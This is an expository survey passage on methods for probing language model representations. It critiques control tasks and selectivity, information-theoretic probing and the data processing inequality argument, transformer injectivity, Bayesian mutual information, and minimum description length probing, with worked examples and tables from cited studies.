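Pimentel and colleagues also object to the design of control tasks. In English, *love* can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same label in every sentence. This removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a task about context. What remains is so simple that a lookup table solves it: if the word appeared in training, return its label, and otherwise return the most common label. If u is the share of test words that did not appear in training and m is the frequency of the most common label, the table's accuracy is

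1 − u(1 − m)

The lookup table tags every known word correctly and gives new words the most common tag. If 3% of test words are new and the most common tag covers 13% of words, the table scores 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or 97.4%, with no learned parameters. If 20% are new, its score falls to 82.6%.

The lookup table is a weaker objection to control tasks than it seems. Although it has no weights, it stores a label for every word type in the training data, and control tasks exist to detect this kind of capacity. Codelength, a measure that penalizes complex probes, would also penalize the table for its stored labels. However, the formula shows that the highest possible control score depends on how many test words are new. This is a practical problem because selectivity can then differ between two corpora or two languages even if the probe and the quality of the representations are the same.

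This may have affected the results in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2021), which trained linear probes on multilingual BERT to predict dozens of grammatical features at once, with 800 training sentences for each of seven languages. The control task gave each word type a random set of features. Selectivity, on a scale where a perfect probe scores 1, peaked at 0.34 for Afrikaans and 0.38 for Spanish, the languages with the most training words, and at 0.46 to 0.50 for Croatian, Hebrew, Finnish and Turkish. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that probes can memorise more when they have more training words, and they treat Korean, at 0.69, as an exception. But Afrikaans has few inflected forms, so they recur often, whereas a language with many forms will have more in its test set that were not in the training data. The number of these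 unseen words could explain part of the pattern, perhaps including the Korean result.

Pimentel and colleagues also question why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since a speaker has to memorise the words of a language. The answer depends on whether the model or the probe does the memorising. A language model may well have memorised that *cabinet* is a noun, and a probe that finds this in the model's vectors has found something the model learned. If the probe instead learned it from its own labelled examples, its score is not evidence of what the model learned. Random labels can only measure the probe's memorising, since the model was never trained on them.

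The objection is stronger for tasks that are mostly vocabulary. Li and Subramani used a control task that gave each word form a random label, and found selectivity close to zero for lemmas. They conclude that high lemma accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations. But a word form nearly always has the same lemma, so predicting lemmas is close to a lookup task, and a probe that does it well should also do well on the control task. We should therefore expect near-zero selectivity even if the model represented every lemma perfectly.

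### The control score also depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang write that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this by comparing GPT-2 with an untrained network of the same architecture. They used a linear probe, an MLP and their own method, probing via prompting. For this task, their method places 200 trained vectors in front of the input and has GPT-2 itself predict the label as the next token. The table gives accuracy in per cent on real part-of-speech tags and on control tags.

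| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, control | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The control labels are equally arbitrary for trained and untrained networks, so a control score that measured only the probe would be the same for both, but the score fell for all three methods. The two ways of judging a method also give conflicting results. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, 19.80 points against 40.81 for the linear probe, which suggests that it memorises the most. On the untrained network, it barely beats always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least by itself.

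In Hewitt and Liang's results, the control score moved in the opposite direction. They placed an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and the linear probe's control accuracy there was 75.7%, compared with 71.2% on the trained first layer. The results probably differ because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2's weights. In both experiments, the probe has to identify the word before it can recall the label, so the control score depends on how easily it can identify words from the vectors. Hewitt and Liang used this dependence to reinterpret a comparison between ELMo's two contextual layers.

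For the dependency-edge control task, a word's vector must also show whether the word comes first in the sentence. The probes score each pair of words separately, so without this information a probe could not follow the rule "attach to the first word", however many words it memorised.

Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes on the same representations and data. If two probes tag equally well and one has a much lower control score, that probe's accuracy depends less on a general ability to memorise. Low selectivity is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the probe could have memorised the task. High selectivity also doesn't show that the model used context. Li and Subramani report selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection, but their linear probe already scored 93.4% on BERT-Base at layer 0, where the vectors contain no context. If the embeddings of plural nouns lie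 close together, real labels are easy to learn and random ones are not, so selectivity is already high at layer 0.

### When selectivity is negative or greater than 1

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes at 19 points during the training of two Pythia models. Two of their 12 tasks were to predict a word's distance from its head and its depth in the syntax tree, meaning the number of links between it and the root. Selectivity on both tasks rose steadily during training but was negative at every point. Distance and depth depend mainly on the sentence, whereas the control labels depend only on the word, which a linear probe can easily identify. So the negative values do not mean that the models had learned nothing about syntax.

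For another five tasks, selectivity was higher than the probe's score on the task itself. The probes had to predict statistics such as how likely a token is after the one before it, and the control task gave each token, pair or triple a random value. No token, pair or triple appeared in both the training and the test data, so the control probe could not use what it had memorised, and its R² was below zero. Subtracting this negative R² raised selectivity above the probe's score, in some cases to more than 1, the highest value R² can take.

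*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes language models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word. No word in its training set appears in its test set, and the paper treats this split as a reason to do without a control task. A lookup table would fail on such data, but a probe can also learn a rule. If the vectors encode a word's letters, a strong enough probe could learn to count them, just as an MLP can compute XOR from two bits that the representation only stores. Success on new words therefore doesn't show whether the model or the probe did the counting. A control task couldn't show this either, since its random labels follow no rule.

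Testing probes separately on words that did and did not appear in training is still informative. Shapiro and colleagues found that some of their Hebrew and Turkish probes did better on unseen words than on seen ones, so memorisation cannot account for most of those probes' success.

Control tasks can also reveal when a probe exploits label frequencies. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained MLP probes to read answers from the internal vectors of six models, and counted a probe as correct if the right answer was among its ten best guesses. On questions about an object's colour, the probes scored above 0.82, but Nadaf rejected all six results because of the control task. A few colours account for most answers, so a probe can do well by listing the most common ones every time.

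### Shuffled labels are a different test

Many recent studies use a simpler control, shuffling the labels across the training examples so that a word or text no longer has a fixed label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes control tasks simply as random labels assigned to inputs. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) shuffles the correct labels of images and takes the resulting low accuracy as support for its probes. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes sorted the evidence given to a model into three classes. They scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on 13 models, but after shuffling their average accuracy was 0.332, almost exactly chance.

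But however much a probe can memorise, it should fall to chance in this test, as with the random labels in the DeepSeek-R1 experiment. Even a lookup table would score about one third on a task with three equally common classes. The result can expose a scoring error or a chance level higher than the researcher assumed, but it does not measure the probe's capacity. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the test more accurately, as a check on the association between labels and representations, and adds a separate classifier that reads only the text.

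In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect concepts such as ambition and envy in seven language models. When they randomised either the training labels or the input tokens, accuracy on the original test set fell to about 50%. They believe this shows that the probes are not learning the concepts on their own, but a probe that had learned a concept entirely from its training examples would fail in the same way. In a more informative test, they compressed the vectors in layer 15 of Llama-3-8B from 4,096 numbers to 40. The ambition probe then had only 40 weights but still reached 78% accuracy, compared with 91% at full size. They acknowledge that a probe's own learning is a matter of degree and may still account for part of its accuracy.

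A good control keeps whatever shortcut the probe might exploit and randomises the rest. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the shortcut is the word type. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which vectors from a model's written reasoning will help it recover the right answer. The possible shortcut here is position, because vectors from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so one control gives every position a fixed random label. A second shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves that position's success rate. All 50 main probes outperformed the second control. On a scale where a perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, the average margin was 0.284 with vectors from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 with those from Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes must therefore have used information in the vectors beyond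 their position.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows that shuffled labels can be misleading as the only control. Its probes detect whether a language model has memorised a passage. With shuffled labels, they scored about 0.5, which is chance. A second control measured how well probes can tell passages apart for reasons unrelated to memorisation, and it reached roughly 0.7 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 on Mistral-7B. With only the shuffled-label control, those 20 to 30 points above chance would have looked like evidence of memorisation.

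## If a larger probe extracts more, why not always use the largest?

Control tasks favour probes that memorise poorly, which are usually small. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that, to measure how much information a representation holds about a property, researchers should use whichever probe predicts the property best, however complex it is.

### How a probe's score bounds mutual information

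Let Y be the label and X the representation. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, for someone who knows only how common each label is. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also has the vector and knows the true probability p(y | x) of each label given that vector. Mutual information is the difference:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

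Nobody knows the true probabilities, but a probe estimates them. If q(y | x) is the probe's estimate, its average cross-entropy on new words splits into two parts:

E[−log₂ q(Y | X)] = E[−log₂ p(Y | X)] + E[log₂ (p(Y | X) / q(Y | X))]

The first part is H(Y | X). The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative: the logarithm is concave, so the average of log₂(q/p) is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p, which is at most log₂ 1 = 0. The cross-entropy is therefore at least H(Y | X), and so

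I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

In the XOR example, where the mutual information is 1 bit, the logistic probe shows only that it is at least 0, while the MLP shows that it is almost 1. Both bounds are correct, but the MLP's is more useful. The best probe gives the tightest bound, but it may not be the largest, because a large probe can overfit and do worse on new words. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

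Hewitt and Liang asked whether a good score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. They argue that learning the task just means the probe's probabilities approach the true ones, so a probe that does this reveals more of what the representation holds.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the dichotomy by rearranging the same equation:

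cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(Y; X) + KL

Pimentel and colleagues point out that a low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information or from low KL. But low KL alone does not guarantee a low cross-entropy. If the labels have 3.61 bits of uncertainty and the probe's cross-entropy is 0.23, the mutual information must be at least 3.38 bits. The distinction matters more when a researcher compares two representations. If both have the same mutual information with the labels, any difference in score must come from KL, which reflects how well each probe learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues next argue that representations normally do have the same mutual information with the labels.

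### BERT holds as much as the sentence

Alain and Bengio used the data processing inequality to show that depth cannot add information. In general form, for any function f,

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Anyone who has X can compute f(X), so f(X) can't tell them anything new about Y. Pimentel and colleagues apply this twice to a sentence S:

I(Y; S) ≥ I(Y; BERT(S)) ≥ I(Y; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(Y; S)

The first step holds because BERT computes its vectors from the sentence. The second holds if some function BERT⁻¹ can recover the sentence from those vectors. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal, and BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. The same reasoning applies to every layer, and to an untrained network that gives different sentences different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, if probing means measuring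 mutual information, searching for syntax in BERT's vectors is nonsensical, because the answer is known before any experiment.

They assume that even a single word's vector is unique to its sentence. This could be true of BERT, which uses the words on both sides, but not of a model that processes text from left to right. In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, such a model computes the vector for *keys* before it reaches *are*, so the vector is the same whichever verb follows. For these models, the equality holds for the vectors at all positions together, or for the last one.

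In 2020 the uniqueness of the vectors was an assumption supported by an informal argument. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for left-to-right transformers with smooth activation functions and a limited context length. The distance between the final vectors of two different prompts is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Some choice of weights gives the prompts different vectors, which rules out the first case, so random starting weights give them the same vector with probability zero. Gradient descent with ordinary step sizes preserves this property. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the vectors of 100,000 real prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two the same. The smallest distance between any two in Llama 3.1 8B was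 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last.

They then recovered the prompts with an algorithm, SIPIT, which works through a prompt from left to right, running the model on candidate tokens until the result matches the recorded vector. From GPT-2's vectors at a single layer, it reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking 28 seconds each on average. SIPIT combined with an ordinary tagger would be the kind of probe Hewitt and Liang warned about, one that does the task by itself.

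Nikolaou and colleagues write that if probes fail, it is not because the information is missing. But SIPIT needs a copy of the model and the vectors at every position, which ordinary probes don't have. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the difficulty is computing the text efficiently. Vectors can also be distinct but very close together. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no collisions, but the smallest separation between prompts could shrink substantially with longer contexts and with aggressive rounding of the model's numbers. A single vector from late in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could therefore determine everything that came before it, but a linear probe might still be unable to use that information.

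### What the sentence adds to the word

Pimentel and colleagues agree with Hewitt and Liang that a probe's score needs a control, but they randomise or remove something in the representation instead of the labels. Their control function c takes a contextual vector, identifies the word it belongs to, and returns a fixed vector for that word. The result no longer depends on the sentence. The gain is the information that this step loses:

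gain = I(Y; X) − I(Y; c(X)) = H(Y | c(X)) − H(Y | X)

By the data processing inequality, the true gain can't be negative. With perfect probes, it would equal the information the sentence provides about the label beyond what the word provides. That amount depends only on the language, so it would be the same for BERT, ELMo or an untrained network with distinct vectors. Pimentel and colleagues accept that perfect probes would therefore teach researchers about language and not about the representations.

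Real probes are imperfect, so they ran the experiment anyway, using multilingual BERT and treebanks in eleven languages. One control replaced each word's BERT vector with its vector from fastText, an older method that builds word vectors partly from pieces of the word. The probes predicted parts of speech and, in a separate task, the label of the link between a word and its head. For the second task, the probe received both words' vectors.

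The table gives the uncertainty about parts of speech, in bits, before and after the probe reads each kind of vector. The last two columns give BERT's estimated gain over fastText as a percentage of the total uncertainty in each task.

| Language | Total | Left with fastText | Left with BERT | Gain, parts of speech | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | −2.0 | 3.1 |
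| Czech | 3.33 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −2.0 | 2.2 |
| Indonesian | 3.24 | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.8 | 8.6 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Marathi | 3.17 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.47 | 0.58 | −3.5 | 1.6 |
| Telugu | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.1 | 6.2 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −4.2 | 1.2 |
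| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

BERT beat fastText on part-of-speech tagging in only five languages. Pimentel and colleagues infer that a word's identity nearly determines its part of speech, which makes tagging a poor test of how much a model encodes about syntax. Dependency labels depend more on context, and BERT did better on them in every language, but the largest gain was only 12.2%, in English. They conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

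That conclusion depends on measuring the gain against the total uncertainty, including the part that fastText already removes. By that measure, even a perfect probe on BERT could have gained only 10.8% on English parts of speech. BERT removed a large share of the uncertainty that the words alone left. For English parts of speech, it removed 0.16 of the 0.39 bits that remained after fastText, or 41%. For English dependency labels, it removed 0.55 of the remaining 1.00 bits, and accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

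A second control gave each word an arbitrary vector, which the probe could adjust during training. These vectors identify the word just as fastText's do, so both have the same mutual information with the labels. Yet on English parts of speech, the arbitrary vectors left 0.64 bits of uncertainty and fastText's left 0.39, a difference of 0.25 bits, which is larger than BERT's gain over fastText. An arbitrary vector is useless for a word the probe did not see in training, whereas fastText can place a new word near words with similar spelling. The experiment was therefore measuring how easily a probe could learn the task from each kind of vector.

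### Why some gains came out negative

The true gain cannot be negative, but the researchers could only estimate it by subtracting one probe's cross-entropy from another's. Each cross-entropy includes its own KL term, so

estimated gain = true gain + KL(fastText probe) − KL(BERT probe)

The estimated gain is negative when the BERT probe's KL from its ideal exceeds the fastText probe's by more than the true gain. For Turkish parts of speech, the estimate was −0.13 bits, so the BERT probe's KL must have been at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limited training data and say they have no remedy.

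The amount of training data cannot be the whole explanation. Marathi had the smallest training set, about 3,000 words, and a positive gain, while Finnish had more than 160,000 words and a negative gain. The Marathi test set had only 412 words, though, so its result may be partly due to chance. The comparison also used a single BERT model for all the languages but separate fastText vectors for each, which may have favoured fastText.

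Positive estimates have the same weakness. BERT's estimated advantage of 0.16 bits in English could be larger or smaller than the true gain, because the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, nevertheless recommend estimating mutual information as such a difference. They prove that a guaranteed lower bound computed from N samples can't exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which makes such guarantees useless when the mutual information is very large. This isn't a problem for parts of speech, because the limit for the 24,958 words in the English test set is about 36 bits, ten times the total uncertainty about the tags.

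Zhu and Rudzicz argue that gain and selectivity are nearly interchangeable as ways to choose a probe, because the two criteria have errors of the same form. Their derivation treats the control labels as independent of the representation, but in Hewitt and Liang's task, a vector that identifies the word also determines its control label. Their experiment also provides little support for the claim. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave equally low correlations. A more natural reading is that the choice between accuracy and cross-entropy also matters a great deal.

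### The encrypted document

Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject the premise that probing estimates mutual information. They adapt Xu and colleagues' example of an encrypted message. Decrypting a document doesn't change its mutual information with its topic, but it does make the information easier to use, and BERT may do the same for a sentence.

They also imagine a representation that gives every possible sentence its own whole number. These numbers have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors. But a probe that had learned the tags for sentence 48,213 couldn't use them to tag sentence 48,214 without the list that matches numbers to sentences. A measure that gives this representation the same score as BERT's cannot show why BERT's is useful.

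Pimentel and colleagues inferred from the data processing inequality that probing might not be well founded. Hewitt and colleagues instead infer that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing", and they propose measuring usable information, or V-information. Their conclusion is better because it explains why the results in eleven languages varied. If the probes had measured mutual information, the fastText vectors and the arbitrary ones would have scored the same. They also observe that the procedure for estimating gain is ordinary baselined probing, which trains one probe on the representation and another on the baseline, then takes the difference between their results.

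The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. In the same 2020 paper, Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define "ease of extraction" rigorously. They mention Xu and colleagues' work on usable information as a possible definition. They note that counting a probe's layers would not be enough, since an MLP with one wide enough hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded range of inputs.

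### Limiting the examples instead of the probe

They still disagree about what to limit. Hewitt and colleagues limit the probe family, and want researchers to choose it for reasons outside the theory. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, reply that restricting probes to linear ones, for example, "seems arbitrary". They concede that the 2020 argument considered only unlimited data, where pre-trained representations would have no purpose. Their alternative is to allow complex probes but limit the number of labelled examples, N:

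information after N examples = cross-entropy without the representation − cross-entropy with it

Both predictors learn from the same N examples. One uses only the labels to learn how common each is, while the other, a probe, also uses the vectors. With no examples, both give every label the same probability, so the difference is zero. The researcher then plots the difference against N. A representation is easier to use if its curve rises sooner.

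Pimentel and Cotterell call this quantity Bayesian mutual information, and it can be negative. For example, suppose a predictor wrongly assigns probability 2/3 to two independent fair coins matching. Before seeing the first coin, it gives heads and tails equal probability for the second, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit. After seeing the first coin, its cross-entropy averages 1.085 bits, so the first coin has provided −0.085 bits of information about the second. Under this definition, a negative result like the Turkish one can mean that BERT's vectors were harder to learn from than fastText's with the examples available, and isn't necessarily an estimation error.

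The experiments covered English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, with training sets that ranged from one example to a whole treebank. With very few examples of dependency labels, probes overfitted to the vectors from BERT and similar models and predicted worse than they did with no vectors, while fastText's simpler vectors already helped. On English parts of speech, random word vectors slowly approached fastText's score as the data grew, as the theory predicts for two representations with the same mutual information. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, made information easiest to extract in English. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT performed about as well as fastText on parts of speech.

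The curves show more than a single score at full data size, but a researcher still has to choose a probe family. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, as N grows, their measure approaches the V-information of the probe's family. It reaches the mutual information only if that family contains the true probabilities. At smaller N, the result also depends on how strongly training keeps the weights small. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that larger probes need more data, so limiting the examples also tends to favour smaller probes. Limiting the data is reasonable for finding out how quickly someone could learn a task from the vectors, but limiting the family is better for finding out whether a later layer could read a property with one matrix multiplication.

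### The same problem in experiments that intervene

The same problem arises when researchers change a model's vectors rather than only reading them. Tests for causal abstraction check whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers use a map to translate the network's vectors into the algorithm's variables, replace one variable's value with its value from another input, and see whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm matches any network under fairly mild assumptions. One assumption is again that different inputs produce different vectors.

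They tested this on sentences such as *Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to*, which should continue with *Juana*. With a complex enough non-linear map, untrained Pythia models matched an algorithm for the task almost perfectly, although they could not do the task. With linear maps, the match followed the largest model's actual performance much more closely as training progressed. When the test sentences used names that were absent from the non-linear map's training data, the match broke down, so some of the map's success was memorisation. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but admit that they can't formally justify this preference, and they write that the debate over probe complexity "was never solved".

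Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, use several probe families and check whether the conclusion changes. They study image networks and measure how well a decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output, starting with a linear decoder and then using progressively wider MLPs. In layers that compress their input, wider decoders kept recovering more. But in 18 of 20 cases, the linear decoder and the widest MLP led to the same conclusion about whether the trained layer or a random one preserved more of its input.

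## How can a probe's complexity be limited or charged for?

A researcher can allow complex probes and penalize their complexity instead of fixing one probe family in advance. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure complexity in bits so they can add it to the cross-entropy. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, keep accuracy and complexity separate and plot one against the other. Lee and Kondor limit the family, but they derive the limit from a principle about coordinates.

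### Sending the labels to Bob

Voita and Titov imagine that Alice has the vector x_i and the label y_i of every word in a corpus, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels, she can always use the uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per word.

Alice can save bits if she and Bob share a trained probe. Information theory provides a code in which each label costs −log₂ p(y_i | x_i) bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to that label. The whole message then takes

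L = −Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i)

bits, which is the probe's average cross-entropy times the number of words.

But Alice trained the probe on labels that Bob does not have, so she also has to convey the probe. If it is a lookup table with a tag for every word, the labels take few bits but the table is long. If it relies on a simple pattern in the vectors, both parts of the message are short. The codelength is the total length of both parts, and minimum description length (MDL) probing minimizes it. Two representations with the same mutual information can therefore have very different codelengths.

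### The variational code

In the variational code, Alice sends the weights and then the labels. The cost of a weight depends on how precisely Bob needs to know it. If a rough value works just as well, she can send a rough value. To make this exact, Voita and Titov replace each weight with a probability distribution over its possible values. Let β be the distribution over all the weights θ after training, and α the prior, a distribution that Alice and Bob agree on before they see any labels. The codelength is

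L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(y_i | x_i)]

where E averages over weights drawn from β. The KL term is the cost of the probe and the rest is the cost of the labels. A weight whose distribution stays the same as its prior costs nothing. Training minimises the sum, so an extra weight is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the labels than it costs. Voita and Titov use a prior that also encourages training to remove whole hidden units, which shows how large a probe each task needs.

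### The online code

In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob agree on an architecture, a random seed and a training procedure, and she sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code. Both then train a probe on those labels. Because they start from the same weights and follow the same procedure, their probes are identical, and Alice can use hers to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels:

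L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_j log₂ p_θj(labels in block j + 1 | their vectors)

Here θ_j stands for the weights learned from the first j blocks. The example below uses invented losses for two representations, A and B, of the same 1,600 words, with four possible tags.

| Words | Training data so far | Bits per word, A | Total, A | Bits per word, B | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none (uniform code) | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
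| 101–200 | 100 words | 0.8 | 80 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 200 words | 0.5 | 100 | 1.4 | 280 |
| 401–800 | 400 words | 0.3 | 120 | 0.8 | 320 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 words | 0.2 | 160 | 0.2 | 160 |
| All | | | 660 | | 1,140 |

By the last block, the probes predict equally well from A and B, so their final scores would show no difference. The codelengths differ by 480 bits because the probe needed far more examples to learn the task from B. Voita and Titov calculate the probe's share of the online codelength by subtracting the total cross-entropy of a probe trained on all the data. If that probe also averages 0.2 bits per word, the labels account for 320 bits, which leaves 340 bits for the probe with A and 820 with B.

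The online code adds up the losses along a learning curve, like the ones Pimentel and Cotterell plot against the number of examples, to give one number.

### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives accuracy in per cent and codelength in kilobits for the real tags and for the control task's random ones. The uniform code would take about 5,100 kilobits. (The accuracies differ slightly from Hewitt and Liang's, which came from the development set instead of the test set.)

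| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Variational, real | Variational, random | Online, real | Online, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

Random tags always took more bits to encode than real ones, even at layer 0, where the probe was more accurate on the random tags. Voita and Titov describe accuracy as wrong there and codelength as right, but it would be fairer to say that the two measure different things. A word always determines its random tag but only usually determines its real one, so a probe that has learned everything it can from layer 0 should be more accurate on random tags, though it needs much more capacity or data to learn them.

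At layer 1, training with the variational code pruned the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for real tags, and to 272 and 260 for random tags. Hewitt and Liang had searched by hand for a small probe that still tagged well, but this method finds one during training.

Layers 1 and 2 had nearly the same accuracy on real tags, and which one scored higher depended on the random seed. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%. With another, they scored 97.38% and 97.48%. Layer 1 had a clearly shorter codelength with all five seeds. Two probes can have equal accuracy but different codelengths because accuracy doesn't measure how confident each probe is, how many weights it needs or how quickly it learns.

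### Codelength on an untrained model

Voita and Titov then replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices but kept the trained word vectors. They compared this version with the original on seven tasks, using a larger corpus for most of them. The table gives accuracy and codelength on three of these tasks. In coreference, the probe decides whether two expressions, such as *the followers* and *they*, refer to the same thing.

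| Task and layer | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Variational, trained | Variational, untrained | Online, trained | Online, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 1 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 209 | 273 | 192 | 294 |
| Dependency labels, 1 | 94.0 | 90.3 | 80 | 103 | 74 | 106 |
| Coreference, 1 | 92.9 | 90.7 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 51 | 65 |
| Coreference, 2 | 92.2 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 54.3 | 55 | 65 |

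The trained model had the shorter code in every comparison except the variational code for coreference at layer 2. The difference on parts of speech looks much larger in kilobits than in accuracy, but the untrained layers still did well. Layer 0 needed 483 kilobits under the variational code. Trained layer 1 needed 274 fewer, and untrained layer 1 needed 210 fewer, about three quarters of the trained layer's saving. Voita and Titov write that the untrained model gains at most half as much from context. Measured as compression ratios, most of their results fit this claim, but this one does not, because the ratio rises by 30.6 with training and by 18.0 without it.

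### What codelength still depends on

Voita and Titov say that MDL probing removes the need to search for probe settings. They tested ten settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. For real tags at layer 1, the variational codelength stayed between 82 and 85 kilobits and the online codelength between 87 and 96. For random tags, the codelengths varied much more, from 468 to 648 kilobits for the variational code and from 477 to 790 for the online code.

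All ten settings were MLPs, however, and the codelength still depends on the probe family. If the labels were the XOR of two bits in the vector, an MLP could soon learn to encode them with almost no bits per label, while a logistic probe would need at least one bit per label on average, however long it trained.

The choice of blocks also affects the codelengths. If Alice sent the first 200 words of the invented example with the uniform code, A would take 780 bits and B would take 1,160. The gap would shrink from 480 bits to 380, even though neither representation had changed. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double it at each step, which keeps the part sent with the uniform code small.

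The variational code depends on the prior, and Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues object that a researcher can "hack" the prior to favour certain probes. They treat a prior based on the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions), as equivalent to a Gaussian prior. But a Gaussian prior penalises the sum of the squared singular values. This strengthens their objection, because the choice between the two priors can change which matrix counts as simpler. A matrix with singular values 3 and 0 has a nuclear norm of 3 and a sum of squares of 9, while a matrix with singular values 2 and 2 has a nuclear norm of 4 and a sum of squares of 8. The first is simpler by the nuclear norm, and the second is simpler by the sum of squares.

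### How control tasks and control functions relate

Control tasks randomise the labels, whereas the control function of Pimentel and colleagues replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for its word. Zhu and Rudzicz derive a relation between them by measuring both in cross-entropy. Let T be the real label, C the control label and R the representation. Then

cross-entropy(C) − cross-entropy(T) = H(C) − H(T) + I(T; R) − I(C; R) + KL_C − KL_T

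where KL_C and KL_T are the KL terms of the two probes. Zhu and Rudzicz's assumption that the control labels are independent of the representation makes I(C; R) zero. The difference then equals the mutual information I(T; R) plus a constant and an error of KL_C − KL_T, which has the same form as the error in the estimated gain.

In Hewitt and Liang's control task, however, the word determines the control label, so I(C; R) equals H(C) for any vector that identifies the word, and the equation reduces to

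cross-entropy(C) − cross-entropy(T) = KL_C − KL_T − H(T | R)

For parts of speech, H(T | R) is small because the context nearly always determines the tag. The difference therefore comes almost entirely from how well the two probes learned their tasks, which Zhu and Rudzicz treat as an error. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that control accuracy changes with the representation. Like codelength, selectivity reflects how much harder random labels are to learn than real ones.

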